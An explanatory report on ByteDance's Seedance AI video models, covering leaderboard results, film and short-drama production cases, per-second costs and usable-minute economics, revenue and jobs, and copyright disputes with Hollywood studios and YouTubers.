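HappyHorse has dropped furthest. In June it was level with Seedance 2.0 in text-to-video with sound, at 1211 points each. In image-to-video with sound, HappyHorse-1.0 was 14 points behind Seedance 2.0 in spring and 79 behind in October. Neither model is likely to have changed that much. Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 as a 720p model in June but no longer did by October, so evaluators may have been watching a sharper version.

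Kling 3.0, from February, is well behind the leaders. Seedance 2.5 should beat it in about 69 of 100 comparisons.

No model leads on every task. Google led text-to-video on Arena in September. It also led image-to-video without sound on Artificial Analysis in October, when Gemini Omni Flash had 1368 points and MiniMax H3 had 1356. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Seedance 2.0 third on the same task without sound, with 1337 points.

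Seedance 2.0's best result was in video editing. On Arena it led Gemini Omni Flash by 1377 points to 1347, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, which covers the summer launch of Google's API. Google's own raters preferred Gemini Omni Flash when they judged 504 editing examples. ByteDance and Google each came first overall in their own tests, so there is good reason to look at outside votes.

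### What became of Sora

OpenAI's decision in March to discontinue the Sora app and API had little to do with how people rated the videos. In April, Sora 2 Pro was fourth in text-to-video on Arena, seven points behind Veo 3.1. In September, it was eleventh with almost the same score, and it was still OpenAI's highest-rated model.

The reported reasons were cost and falling use. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that Sora's daily users fell from about a million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or more than $2 per user. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products.

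A July column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026), treats the project as already closed and gives a running cost of $15 million a day, fifteen times as much, which it attributes to analysts' rough calculations. Its numbers need some caution because it also places Sora 2's first demonstrations in early 2024, when OpenAI had shown only the original Sora. Both accounts say too few people kept using the app, and DoNews reports that 1% still used it after 30 days.

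The same column estimates that Seedance accounted for over 80% of daily spending on AI video and Kling for about 14%. It doesn't define the market, and the figures probably describe China. In June, voters preferred Seedance 2.0 to Kling 3.0 by roughly two to one with sound, and by a much smaller margin without it. Despite those limits, the spending estimate suggests that customers didn't choose between the two models on picture quality alone.

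### Where the votes match ByteDance's results

ByteDance's own tests and public votes agree most clearly that Seedance 2.0 improved on 1.5 pro. Version 2.0 scored far higher on ByteDance's SeedVideoBench, especially in motion. On Artificial Analysis in June, it led 1.5 pro by 211 points in text-to-video with sound, which means it should win 77% of comparisons between the two. ByteDance did not control those votes, so the improvement is about as well established as anything in Seedance's record.

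The votes also support what ByteDance reported about sound, as the comparison with Kling 3.0 in June shows.

| Text-to-video, Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | HappyHorse-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sound | 1211 | 1093 | 1211 |
| Without sound | 1273 | 1250 | 1357 |

With sound, Seedance led Kling by 118 points, which implies that it would win 66% of comparisons. Without sound, it led by 23 points, which implies 53%. HappyHorse tied Seedance when the clips had sound and beat it easily when they didn't. Seedance seems to have won a lot of votes because of its soundtracks.

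The silent result conflicts with ByteDance's finding that its raters were satisfied with the motion in 67% of Seedance 2.0's clips and only 28% of Kling 3.0's. If Seedance's motion were that much better, people watching silent clips should have preferred it by more than 53 to 47. Kling ran at 1080p and Seedance at 720p, so Kling's sharper pictures may have made up for its weaker motion. ByteDance may also have used prompts that required harder movements, or its film professionals may have noticed faults that other viewers overlooked.

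HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points in video without sound, which corresponds to Seedance getting 38% of the votes. If ByteDance had also tested HappyHorse, Seedance 2.0 might not have come first in every picture category.

The public rated Seedance's video editing more favorably than ByteDance's own raters did. ByteDance's raters ranked version 2.0 third for following editing instructions, though first for leaving the rest of the video unchanged. Arena voters judge the whole edited clip, so an unchanged background could easily outweigh a slightly incomplete edit. The competing models also differed, since ByteDance's editing test didn't include Gemini Omni Flash.

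The gains that ByteDance Seed announced for version 2.5 have less support. On Artificial Analysis, 2.5 was only 17 points ahead of 2.0 in October. Given both margins of error, voters would be expected to prefer 2.5 to 2.0 between about 49% and 56% of the time. On Arena, 2.5 was one place below 2.0 in November. Version 2.5 may well be better, but the gain is much smaller than the one from 1.5 pro to 2.0, and a customer who makes short single clips could reasonably keep using 2.0, which is cheaper.

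Public votes can't entirely replace ByteDance's scores, because votes measure which clip people prefer, not whether either clip is usable. If both clips show a hand with six fingers, one of them still wins. A model could take 61% of the votes, and rank just as high, with clips that a director would throw away. ByteDance's usability rates are at least meant to measure whether a clip is good enough.

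Artificial Analysis avoids one weakness of ByteDance's tests by making it hard for anyone to pick the best of several attempts. It generates every clip with standard settings and, where a model lets the user fix the random starting noise, always uses the same value.

### What ten-second clips leave out

Artificial Analysis sets the clip length at ten seconds, which suits some models better than others. Le Recul's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash VS Wan 3.0*, a French comparison, found that the 40 seconds Google advertises for its model consist of ten-second shots, while Wan 3.0 generates 30 seconds in one piece. The ranking therefore tests Google's model at the longest length it can generate in one pass, but Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 at a third of theirs.

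Evaluators who watch only the first ten seconds of a video can't see whether a face changes at 25 seconds. Suppose that 95% of ten-second stretches have no serious fault, and that faults occur independently. Then 86% of 30-second clips (0.95³) would have no serious fault, but only 40% of three-minute videos (0.95¹⁸) would. Two models with the same score on short clips could differ greatly over three minutes if one of them doesn't keep its characters consistent.

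Artificial Analysis no longer includes video extension, Seedance 2.0's weakest task in ByteDance's tests, in its rankings. Its editing test used to include nine prompts that asked models to extend a scene, but the company removed them because they add new footage instead of changing existing footage. Its six rankings cover text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, each with and without sound. None covers reference-to-video with several files, such as when a film-maker supplies 18 images for an orchestra scene.

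The multi-shot scores in *CAST-Bench* and the long-video comparison in *Coda-DaVinci* both suggest a weakness that grows as scenes get longer and more complex. A vote on a single short clip would reveal little of it.

The rankings also may not reflect refusals. Some models decline editing prompts that involve real people or copyrighted material, and Artificial Analysis then scores them only on the prompts they completed. That is fair to the developers, but a customer who needs those edits would be paying for a model that won't make them.

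### Tests with a handful of prompts

Unlike voters, reviewers who run the same prompt through several models can write down what went wrong. In *AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt asked for a street scene in Bath, England, in which a delivery scooter stops at a red light while the camera circles it by 45 degrees. The box on the scooter had to read "BODY PARTS TO YOU" throughout.

Veo 3.1 won clearly, with the right place, action, lettering and camera movement. Seedance 2.0 came second with correct lettering, but the scooter never visibly stopped, and the numberplate and traffic light were faulty. Four other models, including Sora 2 and Wan 2.6, also got the lettering right but failed on other points.

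One person's judgment of one prompt can't outweigh thousands of votes. But the mistake is consistent with an earlier result, because ByteDance's own raters found that Seedance 2.0 was worse at following prompts than at producing good motion. A scooter that glides past a red light may look natural to someone who hasn't read the prompt closely.

钛媒体's hands-on test of version 2.5, *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, appeared on 2 August, two days after the launch. It found the model's videos longer and steadier than before, but with details that still fell short. This is fairly consistent with the votes, because a steadier 30-second video helps people who need one, but the remaining faults in detail would matter more in a short clip.

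Small tests can easily mislead readers who treat the results as success rates. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026), published in January before Seedance 2.0 came out, used nine prompts, and the journalists warned that it was not a comprehensive assessment. If a model succeeded on six of nine prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 88%. The Markup notes that some research benchmarks use several hundred prompts to test abilities such as generating complex motion and scenes with several subjects.

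### Whether viewers can spot a generated clip

Preference votes measure which clip people like more, not how realistic it looks. Some of the Artificial Analysis prompts are for cartoons or clay animation, and even with realistic prompts, people may choose the more attractive clip over the more believable one. To measure realism, researchers have to mix generated clips with real ones and ask viewers to tell them apart.

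In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers' accuracy, averaged over real and generated clips, was 53.5% for text-to-video, when guessing would give 50%, and 71.5% for image-to-video.

These rates would be of little use on a social media feed. If 100 of 1,000 clips were generated from text, viewers who did as well as those in the study would flag 43 of those and 324 of the 900 real clips. Only 12% of the flagged clips would be generated. If the generated clips came from image-to-video instead, the share would rise to 20%.

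The study used only 18 generated clips, so a few unusual ones could shift the result. But the difference between the two techniques is consistent with ByteDance's tests, in which Seedance 2.0's motion also scored lower in image-to-video.

Seedance 2.0 puts an invisible watermark in its videos, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Software that can read the watermark could identify a clip as AI-generated even when viewers see no faults in it. This works only if the model adds a watermark and the watermark survives compression, cropping and re-filming from a screen. H3's weights are available to download, so someone who runs it on their own computer may be able to leave out any watermark.

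## What film-makers and short-drama producers report

Film and television crews have used Seedance for shots they could not otherwise afford, and some of these shots have been broadcast. The most favourable accounts come from ByteDance's partners. Producers on tight budgets also use the model, but they complain that they have to discard clips and that characters and settings change from one shot to the next.

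### A seal and a mudslide

The Chinese television series *小城良方* (roughly "Small-Town Remedy"), shown this autumn, includes a shot of a seal lying on a bed. Viewers wondered online how the crew had filmed it, and Quan Hongkun, the head of the effects company 神力视界, explained in a livestream on 16 November that Seedance 2.5 had generated it. A creature like this takes more than ten production steps and about six months with conventional computer graphics, so an ordinary series would be unlikely to attempt it. Seedance reduced the work to two or three steps, although the team still had to design the seal and find reference footage of real animals moving.

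The same series needed a wide shot of a snowy river. The snow and distant ice looked wrong on location, and the area was too large for artificial snow. The team generated snow with Seedance and combined it with the filmed footage, making near and distant flakes fall at different speeds.

*早春晴朗* (roughly "Clear Early Spring"), a city romance, used Seedance much more, with 918 generated shots making up 46 minutes of the finished series. The shots average three seconds each, so this kind of work hardly needs 30-second clips. Many are ordinary, such as views through car windows. For a bonfire on a beach, the crew lit the actors as if a fire were burning and added generated flames later, because building a real one would have taken too much of the hour or two available.

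The mudslide in *早春晴朗* was harder. Lu Beike, the visual director of the science-fiction series *三体* ("Three-Body"), said in the livestream that filming it would have been dangerous and that the crew would have had to cut the scene on a normal television budget. The team tried Seedance 2.0, kept a conventional effects version in reserve, and used the generated version.

These details come from *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* (2026), a column by the entertainment account 文娱价值官 on the site DoNews. It reads like promotion, and nobody in it complains about the model. The finished shots are still good evidence, because the producers chose to broadcast them. But the column doesn't mention how many clips the teams threw away.

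### Directors abroad and the 4K trials

The American director Jon Erwin used Seedance 2.0 on *Young Washington*, a feature film released in July. According to the DoNews column, Erwin reopened the film two weeks before delivery and remade many of its effects. For a river scene, the crew dug a pit in Ireland and built a simple set in it for the actors. Seedance generated the water and the surroundings. One version took about eight minutes, while a conventional water shot can take months. Erwin also values seeing a rough result while the actors are still on set and there is time to film the scene differently.

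Tom Tykwer, the German director of *Run Lola Run*, is using version 2.5 for a film of 10 to 12 minutes that appears to be a single take. Its Chinese title, *火山高校*, means roughly "Volcano High" and may be a reference to Volcano Engine, whose Chinese name begins with the same word. Tykwer's team filmed fewer than ten actors in a real school, then used Seedance to change the costumes and rooms, add an erupting volcano and fill the school with several hundred students. At 30 seconds per pass, a film of that length would need at least 20 to 24 passes, and the column doesn't explain how the team joins them.

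The column also quotes several studios that tried the 4K version. 神力视界, the company behind the seal, found it much better than the previous generation at interpreting a director's storyboards. 洲荟影业 praised how it imitates different camera lenses, and Tomorrow Film found faces more consistent from shot to shot. Deng Lin, a producer at 四川锦瑞和邦影业, considered the picture good enough for cinemas. EconoTimes lists similar improvements, including sharper small lettering carried over from reference material, but attributes the claims to Volcano Engine. None of these accounts includes measurements or a comparison with another company's model.

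Some film-makers also have a financial reason to be positive. In September, Volcano Engine announced a film programme that offers computing credits, publicity and technical help worth up to a million yuan (about $150,000) per project. Its first projects are two short dramas from the state broadcaster China Media Group. The column doesn't say whether Erwin, Tykwer or the 4K testers received anything similar.

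A case like the mudslide shows that a skilled team, given enough attempts, can use Seedance to produce a particular shot to a professional standard. Estimating how often it succeeds would require counting the failures too, and studios have little reason to publicise tests that went badly. Even a complete count from one production would reflect that production's scripts, staff and standards.

### 115,446 attempts at one film

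Higgsfield, an American company that resells access to Seedance, has published a count of the generations for *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film made entirely with AI to showcase Seedance 2.0. The records list 115,446 generations, including 14,593 in a folder for reworked material. The film cost $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing, according to 钛媒体's August article about the company. Higgsfield made the film partly as an advertisement, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of failures.

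市象's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (2026) reports that the team generated more than 16,000 video clips and 10,000 images for the first 22 minutes and kept 253 shots, or about one in 63 clips. Many of the rejected clips may have been usable by the standard of ByteDance's tests, because a director choosing the best of 60 versions will also reject good ones.

The number of attempts fell sharply as the team gained experience. One large action sequence in the middle of the film took 4,000 to 5,000 generations, while some later scenes took only 10 to 20. The later scenes may have been easier, but the team says it worked out a reliable method only near the end.

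Much of that method makes up for the model's lack of memory between clips. Each character had a card with one picture of the face and two of the full figure, from the front and from behind. The team accepted a card only after generating the character ten times in different poses and lighting and recognising the character every time. For each scene, the team also described the floor plan in writing, including the landmarks and the camera's position, and pasted that description into every prompt.

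The prompts described muscle movements, such as a jaw that tightens and relaxes or a slow blink followed by two fast ones, and avoided words such as "sad" and "angry". Some were as long as 3,000 Chinese characters. Writing such a prompt requires knowing a good deal about directing actors.

### When the better model is harder to use

Cao Yun works for a company in Hangzhou that wants to release an AI-made animated feature in cinemas. Cao told 市象, a business-news account published on 钛媒体, that after half a year the company had only about 20 minutes of film. Seedance can produce a good-looking shot, but it is hard to match with the dozens of shots before and after it. Fast cutting in short dramas can hide a changed coat or a shifted table, but cinema audiences have more time to notice. The team repairs many shots by hand or builds parts of them in 3D software.

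Raising the resolution also changed the output. The team would test a prompt cheaply at 480p, then get a noticeably different clip when they ran it again at 1080p or 4K. The company eventually lowered its target from 4K to 1080p and gave each employee a computing allowance. Exceeding the allowance, or producing nothing usable with it, counts against an employee's performance rating.

Cao's team went back to Seedance 2.0 after trying 2.5, which was supposed to help. The older model fills in details that a vague prompt leaves out, while 2.5 follows instructions more literally and gives worse results when the user can't describe the camera position, lighting and acting precisely. Failed clips count against the staff's performance ratings, so they preferred 2.0, whose results they could predict. An experienced director would probably find 2.5's literalness an advantage.

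The web drama *被裁掉的女孩* ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off") shows why a model shouldn't be judged by the success of a film. Its first season, which the team made with a fairly basic tool called LibTV, drew more than 300 million plays on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The team made the second season with Seedance 2.5, and viewers complained about a weaker plot and a more obvious AI look. 市象 blames the rush to produce episodes and the team's unfamiliarity with the new tool. The seasons are also hard to compare because LibTV offers several models, including Seedance, so the first season may have used an earlier version of Seedance.

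### What 30 seconds and local edits changed

钛媒体's reviewers had a better experience when they gave version 2.5 six tasks just after its launch. They found that most scenes needed only one or two attempts. In a 30-second farewell at a railway station, the face, lighting and mood stayed consistent, and there were no joins to repair. In a sword fight between two characters, neither one's face or clothes changed.

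The model was less successful at extending clips. The reviewers asked for ten more seconds of the sword fight, which had ended with the two fighters standing back to back. The model held that pose too long, then started a new fight only loosely connected to the first. The costumes and faces matched, so the weakness was in the storytelling. That consistency improves on the missing and duplicated characters ByteDance reported for 2.0, although one example can't show how often 2.5 avoids those errors.

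Adding reference files introduced other mistakes. Given 30 images plus video and sound, the model made a drinks advertisement in the right style, but it showed lemons being picked and orange juice as the finished drink. Users can add up to ten reference videos, but their combined length can't exceed 30 seconds.

Local editing worked well in the one case the reviewers tried. A video of a robot arm opened with an unrequested close-up of a pen. When they asked the model to replace the pen with a phone, it did so without changing the rest of the video. Moderation was more of a nuisance. The system rejected the station and sword-fight prompts until the reviewers shortened or reworded them, although neither contained anything clearly sensitive.

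Editing a clip may not save money. According to Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing*, a reseller's price page, a customer who supplies a video pays a lower rate, but pays for the video's full length as well as for the new clip. On Volcano Engine's list, that rate is 42 yuan per million tokens, compared with 70 yuan for requests without a video. If Volcano Engine counts tokens the same way, editing a ten-second clip costs 2 × 42 ÷ 70 = 1.2 times as much as generating a new one. Editing is still worth it when generating a new clip would probably spoil something that already works.

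### What a second costs

ByteDance charges for video by the token. Pika, a video company that also resells Seedance, gives the formula as width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024. A second of 720p video at 24 frames per second uses 1280 × 720 × 24 ÷ 1,024 = 21,600 tokens. Seedance 1.0's compression produces the same number of tokens, so the billing unit probably began as a count of the model's own tokens.

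In March, Volcano Engine priced version 2.0 at 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan with video input. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) also reports that a 15-second clip used about 308,880 tokens, which comes to 14.2 yuan. TechNode (2026) rounded this to one yuan, or $0.14, per second. Version 2.5 launched at 70 yuan per million tokens, according to *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology channel of the Chinese news site ifeng. That was about 50% more than version 2.0.

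| Price per second of new video, without video input | In China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, 720p | ¥0.95 | |
| Seedance 2.0, 1080p | | $0.37 |
| Seedance 2.5, 480p | ¥0.67 | $0.10 |
| Seedance 2.5, 720p | ¥1.51 | $0.23 |
| Seedance 2.5, 1080p | | $0.57 |
| Seedance 2.5 Flash, 720p | ¥0.99 | $0.15 |

The yuan prices for 2.0 and 2.5 follow from the token rates. The dollar prices for 2.5 at 480p and 720p are BytePlus rates quoted by the reseller CometAPI. The 1080p prices are Artificial Analysis' October prices per minute divided by 60, assuming they were for 1080p output. Segmind's 1080p rate comes to $0.60 a second, about 5% more, which supports that assumption for 2.5. Segmind lists no 4K rate. A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame, so 4K video would cost about $2.27 a second at the same rate per token.

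From August, ByteDance offered discounts on Seedance without lowering the list price of 2.5. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026) reports that it discounted the smaller 2.0 models for a month from 7 August, with 2.0 mini starting at about 0.2 yuan a second at 720p. An unnamed reseller told 钛媒体 that by September salespeople were offering 2.0 at as little as 55% of its list price and 2.5 at 88%. Earlier in the year, even customers with annual contracts worth ten million yuan had struggled to get a discount.

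Seedance 2.5 Flash came out in November and costs about 34% less than the standard model, according to 凤凰网科技's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 flash* (2026). 葉 (2026) reports in *字节跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成* that Flash still makes 30-second clips and is almost twice as fast, but stops at 720p and accepts 20 reference files instead of 50. ByteDance says Flash is better than 2.0, the spring's best model. If so, customers can now get a better model for about the same price as 2.0.

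### The cost of a usable minute

With discarded clips included, a usable minute costs

60 × price per second ÷ share of clips kept

| Case | Price per second | Share kept | Cost of a usable minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: 2.5 Flash at 720p, simple shots | $0.15 | 80% | $11 |
| Middle: 2.5 at 1080p, one clip in four kept | $0.57 | 25% | $136 |
| Dear: 2.5 at 1080p, as selective as *Hell Grind* | $0.57 | 1.6% | about $2,160 |

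The expensive case costs almost 200 times as much as the cheap one, mostly because a smaller share of clips is kept. The cheap case assumes a success rate close to Seedance 2.0's in ByteDance's own tests. 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that version 2.0 raised the share of usable clips from 20% to 90%, but gives no source.

The computing for *Hell Grind* cost $400,000 for 95 minutes, or about $4,200 per finished minute. That is more than the expensive case, even though Seedance 2.0 is cheaper than 2.5. The bill includes images, and the formula assumes that film-makers use all of every clip they keep. The 253 shots in the first 22 minutes average about five seconds, so if the team cut them from 15-second clips, it paid for about three times as much footage as it used.

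ByteDance introduced a Draft mode in September to make failed attempts cheaper. The user tries ideas at 480p and pays for 1080p only once a draft looks right. The company says this saves 57% on a five-second clip that takes four attempts. That matches the list prices, at which four attempts at 1080p cost $11.37, while four drafts and one final version cost $4.90. But this assumes the final version works the first time, and Cao's team found in August that higher-resolution versions often came out differently. If the final version needs a second run, the saving falls to 32%.

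Short-drama producers have much less room for failed clips than film studios. Xiao Yu's company in Zhengzhou, another of 市象's examples, makes animated dramas as a subcontractor several levels down and gets about 500 yuan ($70) per finished minute. A producer interviewed by 钛媒体 under the pseudonym Zhong Ming won't let computing exceed a third of a project's cost. By that rule, Xiao Yu's company could spend at most 167 yuan per minute on computing. To stay within that limit, it would have to keep at least 54% of the clips it generates with Seedance 2.5 at 720p, or at least 36% with Flash.

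Xiao Yu's team uses Seedance 2.5 for a character's first close-up and for the large scenes that clients see in the sample, then makes most of the remaining episodes with 2.0 or a cheaper model.

### Revenue

ByteDance hasn't published Seedance's revenue. The best evidence is from Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, who told 36氪 that Seedance brings in more than half of this year's revenue from selling access to AI models. *揭秘字节 Seedance* (36氪, 2026) gives no total, so Seedance's revenue can't be calculated from that share.

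Several revenue figures for Seedance were circulating by June. One, from an unnamed source, appears in 钟's *字节跳动 Seedance 2.0 视频生成模型月营收已超 10 亿元，仍在爬升期* (2026). The same article says Seedance 2.0 can make 120-second videos, eight times its real limit for a single pass, so it isn't a good source for anything else. On 23 June, Tan said that all the revenue figures then circulating were too high (财联社, *火山引擎总裁澄清Seedance收入传闻*, 2026).

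Estimates of the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service) range from 70% in an earlier press report to 90% from AI professionals who spoke to 36氪. Tan said the profit was lower than people thought but gave no number. The large discounts in September suggest ByteDance had some margin to give up.

钛媒体 reported in August that users outside China accounted for about half of Seedance 2.0's API use by the end of June, up from a third. It also reported that MiniMax's rival model H3 costs 0.8 yuan a second, a twelfth of the price of Seedance 2.5. But H3's price is about half of Seedance 2.5's list price at 720p, so the article's other figures need some caution too.

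### Whether AI short dramas have peaked

Many of Seedance's first large customers came from the short-drama business, which makes series of very brief episodes, usually for phones. In September, 钛媒体 declared that the market for AI-made short dramas had peaked, relying on interviews with a few producers, a reseller and a person close to ByteDance, most of them anonymous. The person close to ByteDance also said that Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall and that H3 had taken about 20% of the market's customers, mostly smaller ones.

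Producers argue that the supply of AI dramas has grown faster than the time viewers have to watch them. An ordinary AI drama costs 50,000 to 80,000 yuan, while a live-action one often costs 400,000 to 500,000, so every company made more AI dramas. Only about 2% of dramas in China become hits. Abroad, some payments have fallen to a dollar or less per 10,000 views. One team earned only a little over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) from five dramas for foreign audiences, although several of them got 20 to 30 million views within two weeks.

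China's broadcasting regulator counted almost 550,000 short dramas released in the first ten months of 2026, more than 94% of them made with AI, according to 钛媒体's November opinion piece. That is about 1,700 AI dramas a day. The piece also cites research by the investment bank Nomura that found 168 million people a day used Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, in July, compared with 155 million for China's four main long-video services combined. Hongguo also shows live-action dramas, so not all of those people are watching AI dramas.

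Both accounts can be true, because output was still enormous in the autumn but producers seem to earn less from each drama, which makes them more sensitive to the price of a model. It is fair to say that the easy profits have "peaked", but there is no good evidence yet that the number of dramas or viewers has.

In June, Tan said film and short drama were a very small part of Seedance's uses, and listed others such as product videos in several languages, industrial training and synthetic data for self-driving cars. 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026) also mentions robotics companies that use Seedance to generate data. Tan may have been counting kinds of use rather than revenue, and had an obvious interest in showing that demand was broad.

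### Jobs and pay

The available accounts of jobs come from individual producers and employees. None is based on a study, a union's figures or official statistics, so they don't show whether AI video has raised or lowered employment in the industry.

Erwin says the television series *House of David* employs about 600 people a year and might never have started without AI tools. In Chinese short drama, the news is mostly bad. A producer whom 钛媒体 calls Li Li said her company had begun laying people off and the other teams she knew were shrinking too. In the first half of the year, people in the business could get a raise by changing jobs. By September, some were taking pay cuts to change jobs, and others couldn't find work.

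Managers at Xiao Yu's company measure how much usable footage each employee produces per unit of computing power. The company dismissed nearly ten people in one week while still hiring others.

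## Copyright, likeness and labelling: the legal record

Hollywood's objections to Seedance 2.0 led to angry letters and then an agreement, but no studio is known to have sued ByteDance over the model. A group of YouTubers has sued the company over its training data, and a judge has decided only that their case can continue. No court is known to have ruled on whether Seedance infringes copyright. The dispute still affected the release of version 2.0, which ByteDance held back from most countries for several weeks while it was going on.

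| Date in 2026 | What happened | What kind of record it is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The Motion Picture Association tells ByteDance to stop | Public statement |
| 13 to 20 February | Studios, then the association, send cease-and-desist letters | Allegations made outside court |
| May | Judge lets studios sue MiniMax, a rival video developer | Ruling that the claims are plausible |
| 17 August | The association and ByteDance announce an agreement | Private agreement with undisclosed terms |
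| 29 September | Judge approves a handover of Midjourney's training data | Procedural order |
| 2 October | Judge lets YouTubers sue ByteDance | Ruling that the claims are plausible |

### The letters of February

The clip that made the dispute famous shows Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. The film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted it on X. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces a post from 11 February in which he joked about whether Hollywood was "cooked".

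The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, responded on 12 February, the day ByteDance officially announced Seedance 2.0. It accused the service of using American copyrighted works without permission on a massive scale "in a single day", and ByteDance of launching it without meaningful safeguards (Motion Picture Association, 2026).

Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney accused ByteDance of training on its works without payment and of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of its characters. It also accused the company of treating those characters as if they were in the public domain, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. For someone who wants a video of Darth Vader, a model that generates one on request serves much the same purpose as a library, though it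 contains weights rather than film clips.

Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures had also sent letters by 20 February, when the MPA sent its own. This was the association's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA attached examples and gave ByteDance until 27 February to state in writing what it had done.

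The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had a different objection, to the use of its members' faces and voices. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis quotes the union's condemnation of "blatant infringement". The Cruise and Pitt clip fits the union's objection better than a copyright claim, because a scene of two men fighting on a roof may not copy any film, and copyright does not protect Brad Pitt's face.

ByteDance replied on 15 February that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) describes ByteDance rushing to block famous characters and celebrity deepfakes. But the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) noted in early March that ByteDance hadn't explained what it would change.

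The words "by users" matter because if users are the infringers, ByteDance is at most responsible for helping them, which is harder to prove. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports that the MPA rejected this view in its letter, arguing that ByteDance had built the infringement into the product, first by training on studio films without permission and then by releasing the model without safeguards.

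Two US senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Peter Welch, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, demanding that the company shut down Seedance 2.0. They called its promised safeguards a delay tactic, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and ByteDance kept the model running.

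### Copying works to train a model

A company has to copy videos to train a video model. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges decide each case by considering the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reports that Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, relied on fair use when Disney and Universal sued it in 2025. The best argument for developers is that a model learns general patterns, such as how a cape moves in the wind, from an enormous number of works and uses them to make something new. Copyright has never covered such patterns, and human animators also learn them by watching films.

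The studios' best reply is that the developer copies whole films and sells a product that makes film footage, so it competes in the same market as the companies whose work it copied. They can add that it could have paid for a licence. This argument is stronger against a video generator than against a program that sorts films by genre.

The best-known American rulings on fair use in AI training concern text. In June 2025, a judge held that Anthropic could train its model on books it had bought legally, according to Wallis, a lawyer who reviewed the year's cases. Anthropic still paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports.

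Another court ruled against the developer Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions, to train a legal search tool. The court found strong signs of copying in 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes it compared and rejected the fair use defence, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training is not fair use*. Jenner & Block represents the studios against MiniMax, so it has reason to draw attention to this case. Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, so it competed with the copyright owner more directly than most AI developers are accused of doing.

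A British case shows that the place of training can matter too. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an "infringing copy", because it didn't store Getty's photographs. If ByteDance trains its models outside the countries where studios want to sue, it could raise a similar defence.

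#### The YouTubers' case

Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics, who all make YouTube videos, have sued ByteDance. They allege that it scraped millions of videos from YouTube to train video generators and got around the site's technical protections to do so. They want to represent other creators in the same position.

ByteDance (2026) asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the case and filed its last brief on that request on 27 August. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 2 October. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. Plausibility is a low bar, because at this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim.

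The case has a 2025 docket number, so it predates Seedance 2.0. The model named in MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) is MagicVideo, an earlier ByteDance generator. The case could still become important for Seedance. A circumvention claim doesn't require any generated clip to resemble the plaintiffs' videos, so output filters would not help ByteDance defend against one. If the case continues, the creators will also want to see what ByteDance collected and which models it trained on that material.

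The Midjourney case gives an idea of how much a court can make a developer disclose. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes the 29 September order, which both sides had agreed on. Midjourney must identify everywhere it stores the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. It must then copy all of this data, including the captions, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

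ByteDance described the sources of Seedance 1.0's training videos only as public and licensed repositories, and gave no sources for version 2.0. "Public" may just mean that anyone can watch the videos, as with most videos on YouTube.

### Producing recognisable characters

The studios can support claims about the model's output more easily than claims about its training, because they can test the product themselves and compare a generated Yoda with the original without access to the training data.

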